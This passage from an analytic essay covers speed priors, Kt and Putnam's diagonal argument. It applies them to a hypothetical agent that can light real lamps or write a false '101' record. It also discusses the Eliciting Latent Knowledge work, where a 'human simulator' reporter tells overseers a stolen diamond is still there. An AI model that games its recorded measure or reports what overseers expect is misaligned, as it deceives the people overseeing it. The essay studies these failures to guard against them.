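| Shortest program within 10^6 steps | 130 | 170 | A by 40 |
| Shortest program within 10^12 steps | 130 | 140 | A by 10 |
| Kt, or the variant speed prior | 140 | 160 | A by 20 |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 270 | 270 | Neither |

As predictors, speed priors keep much of what made the universal prior attractive. Filan and colleagues consider sequences that a program can generate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. On these sequences, the number of mistakes that either speed prior makes grows at most with the logarithm of the length. The variant also has a good error bound for random processes whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time. Nobody has proved such a bound for Schmidhuber's prior, because squaring 2^(−|p|) penalises the long programs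 that random data require.

Penalizing running time also makes the ranking depend on the reference machine in a second way, because machines differ in speed. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022) points out that even the kind of Turing machine matters. In one of its examples, a machine with one tape can check whether a string of N symbols consists of some zeros followed by equally many ones in about N log N steps, and a second tape reduces that to about N. Filan and colleagues assume that one universal machine can simulate another with at most a polynomial slowdown, but a polynomial slowdown multiplies the logarithm of the time, so it adds the most bits to slow programs. Suppose a second machine runs the same programs in the square root of the number of steps. A then totals 130 + 5 = 135 bits and B totals 110 + 25 = 135, so A no longer ranks ahead of B.

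### Distortion or improvement

Kt has distorted the ranking if the standard is K, but has corrected it if the standard is what the designers wanted. Whether running time should count at all depends on what it could be evidence of.

According to an article from Serious Science, the speed prior is a reasonable way to turn resource limits into prior probabilities. The article assumes that some finite program computes the whole history of our universe. If whatever runs that program has limited resources, a slow world-model deserves less weight than a fast one of the same length. A slow observer bridge could deserve less weight for the same reason, if producing an observer's experience involves running the bridge.

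This argument doesn't extend to value bridges, because nothing in the world has to run them. The agent runs a value bridge to find out what its designers meant. At a billion steps per second, B's 110-bit program takes about 12 days, so the agent can't use it for everyday decisions. That is a reason to switch to B's 140-bit program, which gives the same readings in a second, rather than to a bridge with a different goal.

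Kt also favours the lamps here only because of the invented running times. Reading a number from a block of memory is usually faster than recognising lamps among particles. If we swap the times, so that A takes 10^15 steps and B's shortest program takes 1,000, Kt gives A 180 bits and B 120, and B's lead grows from 20 bits to 60. Many things people value are slow to assess but have a fast proxy. For example, establishing that a patient has recovered takes longer than reading "recovered" on a chart.

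### Restricted languages and learned predictors

A different approach still ranks bridges by length alone but measures length in a weaker language. Work on minimum description length often does this, with a statistician choosing the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of the data in some agreed code. For bridges, the code might be a language that can add, compare and count over a finite region but has no open-ended loops. Every program in it halts, so the agent can find the shortest one by trying them in order, and no bridge written in it has gaps. But some computable bridges have no program in the language.

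The invariance theorem no longer applies either. Its proof needs an interpreter, and a language in which every program halts generally can't express an interpreter even for itself. Description lengths in two such languages can therefore differ by any amount. A language with an operation for counting bright spots might describe A in 20 bits, while another can't describe A at all. Sterkenburg notes that every computable predictor corresponds to some code and favours whatever has a short description in that code.

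A neural network can learn a bridge from examples without anyone writing a code for it, and there is some evidence about which functions networks tend to compute. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 experiment by Chris Mingard and colleagues on networks that compute Boolean functions, which turn a row of yes-or-no inputs into a single yes or no. They set the networks' parameters at random and found that simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. A function's probability was roughly 2^(−C), where C is a complexity measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, a method that shortens text by referring back to repeated passages. The pattern hardly changed when they drew the parameters from a different distribution.

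So a network trained on cases where A and B agree may well lean towards whichever compresses better, which need not be the one with the lower locating cost. Lempel-Ziv compression exploits repetition, so it can't shorten the binary digits of pi, although a short program can print them. Sterkenburg doubts that treating such a bias as a stand-in for the universal prior is useful or even meaningful. He sees it as one particular bias among many, which suits some data and not others. An experiment on Boolean functions doesn't show whether it suits lamps better than records of lamps.

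### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computable method, and so no computable prior, can learn every computable pattern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued this in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction.

For any computable prior p over infinite sequences of zeros and ones, there is a computable sequence D to which p gives probability zero. Each bit of D is 1 if p gives 1 a probability below one half given the earlier bits, and 0 otherwise. Each bit therefore has a probability of at most one half given the earlier bits, so the first n bits together have a probability of at most 2^(−n), which goes to zero as n grows. D is computable because a program can calculate p and follow this rule.

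The sequence that a computable prior fails to learn can be very simple. A prior that treats every bit as a fair coin toss always gives 1 a probability of one half, so its D is all zeros. Even after a million zeros, this prior gives the next zero a probability of only one half. Another computable prior could easily learn that sequence, but it would have a different D. The universal prior avoids this problem only because it is uncomputable.

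Filan and colleagues use the same construction to prove that no algorithm can closely approximate either speed prior in polynomial time. If one could, a program could generate the corresponding D in polynomial time. The approximation would predict every bit of D wrongly, but it should make only a logarithmic number of mistakes on any sequence generated that quickly. A speed prior can predict every sequence in the polynomial-time class because it lies outside that class, just as the universal prior is itself uncomputable.

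### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the universal prior answer the machine-dependence objection by pointing out that exact universal priors converge when given the same data, and they answer the uncomputability objection by offering computable approximations. According to Sterkenburg, the philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that defenders can't rely on both replies.

Exact universal priors converge because they assign probability zero to the same events, but two computable approximations, p and q, may not. By Putnam's argument, p assigns probability zero to some computable sequence, but q could assign that sequence a positive probability and rule out another that p allows. If the world produces the sequence that p rules out, only q can learn it.

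The two sets of predictions may even move apart. If p gives positive probability to an event that q rules out, p must also give positive probability to polarisation, in which shared evidence drives the predictions towards the greatest possible disagreement.

A defender who insists on convergence therefore has to keep the exact universal prior, which no scientist or computer can use. With an approximation, the defender loses the guarantee that evidence will correct a gruesome machine, and has to explain after all why some machines are better than others. Even two people who agree on a machine may approximate its prior differently, for example by cutting programs off at different times, and that difference may also last forever.

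One response is to accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. Those would converge, but they would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance. This assumes more about the world than that it is computable, which Solomonoff's prior was supposed to avoid. Subjective Bayesians would not object, because they expect a prior to express somebody's assumptions.

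Another response treats the exact prior as the agent's real prior and the approximation as a tool for calculating with it, as an engineer uses 3.14 without believing that pi ends there. This would resolve the dilemma if an agent could have an uncomputable prior. But a physical agent can presumably represent and act on only computable probabilities, so it is unclear what would make the uncomputable prior the agent's own.

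The dilemma removes the guarantee that approximations converge, but it doesn't show that they usually diverge. For example, two agents that assign different positive weights to the same thousand world-models will still converge if one of those models is true.

For A and B, uncomputability removes a reply that already failed, since even exact universal priors don't converge on one value bridge when several predict the same observations. But the method of approximation is a second choice, besides the reference machine, that evidence can't correct. Suppose two lamp-keeping agents use the same machine, and each picks the bridge with the shortest program that finishes within its step limit. Each can light 100 lamps or enter a false "101". The agent with a limit of 10^12 steps lights the lamps and the one with a limit of 10^16 enters the false number, however long the agents operate.

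### Approximating an ideal

Solomonoff called his prior a "gold standard" for induction systems. On this view, a limited reasoner should approximate the prior as closely as its resources allow, and more computing power will bring it closer. Sterkenburg objects that any computable method approximates some universal prior. An explicit construction makes this objection easier to assess.

Suppose a computable code describes bridges in any chosen order, with the favourite bridge at 1,000 bits and every other bridge longer. A machine V reads one bit. If the bit is 0, V decodes the rest of the program with that code. If it is 1, V waits for a trillion steps and then runs the rest on an ordinary universal machine U. V is therefore universal too. Every bridge whose shortest program on U is under 999 bits needs exactly one more bit on V, so U and V rank these bridges identically. But if the agent stops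 every program after a trillion steps, it finds only the descriptions in the arbitrary code. An approximation can therefore give a ranking unrelated to the exact one, even when the exact one is ordinary.

Kt is harder to manipulate in this way. A trillion steps of waiting adds only about 40 bits, far too little to make the 1,000-bit descriptions competitive. The designer would have to make V wait for roughly 2^900 steps. This is an advantage of Kt over a fixed limit, although it doesn't help against the rigged machines that give one bridge a short, fast code.

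A defender can reply that we should choose an ordinary machine first and approximate its prior. Approximation then has a definite meaning, since a longer time limit never gives a worse bound on any one locating cost. Sterkenburg answers that arguments for a particular machine have to come from outside the theory, which supports all universal priors equally because they all learn every computable pattern. The theory also doesn't show which approximations do better in the short run. In his view, it then offers little more than the advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks it is more useful to accept that every method has a bias and to study that bias. For the lamp-keeping agent, that means asking whether its method favours records over lamps.

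### Two translators

AI safety researchers have studied a competition much like the one between A and B. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

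Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to be a direct translator, which finds the relevant facts in the predictor's model and expresses them in human terms. A human simulator instead reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers whenever a person can tell what happened. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the human simulator answers that the diamond is there, even if the predictor had to represent the swap to predict the video. The direct translator corresponds to bridge A, and the human simulator to the unwelcome third bridge, which fitted every label by predicting what the designers would report.

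Christiano and colleagues first try to use better data to separate a reporter that says what the predictor knows from one that simulates a human. A person could operate the vault and label tampering that would deceive an onlooker, or AI assistants could help people understand more of what the predictor knows. For each proposal, they describe a reporter that fits every label by simulating a better-informed human. In the worst case, the best predictive model has no counterpart to familiar objects such as diamonds, so people can't use it to label anything except the observations. This is the ontological crisis that de Blanc described. Christiano and colleagues conclude that training also needs a built-in preference among the reporters that fit the data.

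A penalty on the reporter's length is in effect a locating-cost prior over value bridges, and it favours the wrong reporter, the human simulator, once the predictor is large enough. The translator has to connect human concepts to the predictor's, so it can keep growing as the predictor grows, while the human simulator mainly has to describe how people think. According to *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, if a large predictor reasons in unfamiliar concepts, it may be simpler for the reporter to answer questions from the predictor's input than to translate its conclusions. For example, if the translator is always a thousandth as long as the predictor and the human simulator takes a billion bits (both figures are invented), the simulator is shorter for any predictor of more than 10^12 bits. One critic objected that the simulator may grow as well, because a larger computing budget also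 allows better AI assistants, and the reporter has to simulate a person who has learned from them.

A penalty on running time looks more promising, because the direct translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions about what happened, while the human simulator has to infer them again from the video. But the translator's running time may grow with the predictor's model, even if the simulator's does not. Christiano and colleagues judge that speed penalties give the direct translator a meaningful advantage but "do not solve the problem on their own".

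*Musings on the Speed Prior*, a later reply, points out that the direct translator has to beat every other mapping that fits the data, and that a strong enough speed penalty favours a lookup table of memorised answers. A table of 1,000 readings between 0 and 100 takes about 7,000 bits and almost no time to consult. Suppose a program that recognises lamps takes 10^12 steps. Kt adds 40 bits for that running time, so the program easily beats the table. A penalty of one bit per million steps adds a million bits, so the table scores better, although it gives no answer for any state it doesn't contain.

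A prior can't penalize only running time either. Infinitely many programs finish within 1,000 steps, so, as *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* explains, the prior must also penalize length for its weights to add up to one. One suggestion is to count the logic gates in a circuit, since only finitely many circuits have a given number of gates. This measures size and effort together, but a designer still has to decide which gates to allow.

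Another idea was to reward reporters whose answers depend closely on the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator could ignore that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses the state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers vary with the state as much as the reward requires, and it is much simpler and faster than the direct translator in cases where the human simulator is.

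Some researchers have since looked for the translator directly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes a search for patterns in a model's internal activity that indicate the truth even when the model's output is false. A classifier called a probe turns these patterns into an answer. A simple probe is a bridge in a very restricted language, so it is easy to find, but it can be the right bridge only if the model already represents the relevant fact in a form the probe can read.

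The two translators show that a substitute for K can change the ranking of bridges even when they are not nearly tied. Penalties on length and on time can favour different kinds of bridge, and the rankings they produce can change as the world-model grows, even if the human concepts the bridge must express stay the same.

### What an approximation has to preserve

No algorithm can rank all strings correctly by their complexity, K. If one could decide which of any two strings has the higher K, a short program could use it to find and print the most complex million-bit string, which would then have low complexity. The same contradiction proves that K is uncomputable.

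An agent that picks a single bridge needs only the right one ranked first, not the full order or the absolute lengths. Shared errors cancel, so only errors that differ between bridges can change the ranking. Suppose each cost is wrong by a shared amount plus an individual error of at most e bits in either direction. A lead of more than 2e bits then survives, so B's 20-bit lead is safe if the individual errors stay below 10 bits. Kt reversed the ranking because it added 10 bits to A and 50 to B, a difference of twice B's lead.

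If the agent averages over bridges, its decision depends on how far one bridge leads as well as on which one leads. If electricity is free, a false "101" beats lighting 100 lamps only when the odds for B are above 100 to one, a lead of about 6.6 bits. An approximation that reduced B's lead from 20 bits to 7 would leave the decision unchanged, but one that reduced it to 6 would make the agent light the lamps. The agent would also light them under Schmidhuber's prior, which makes the two bridges about equally probable. Two leading bridges can swap ranks without changing what the agent does if the same action is best under both in every choice it will face.
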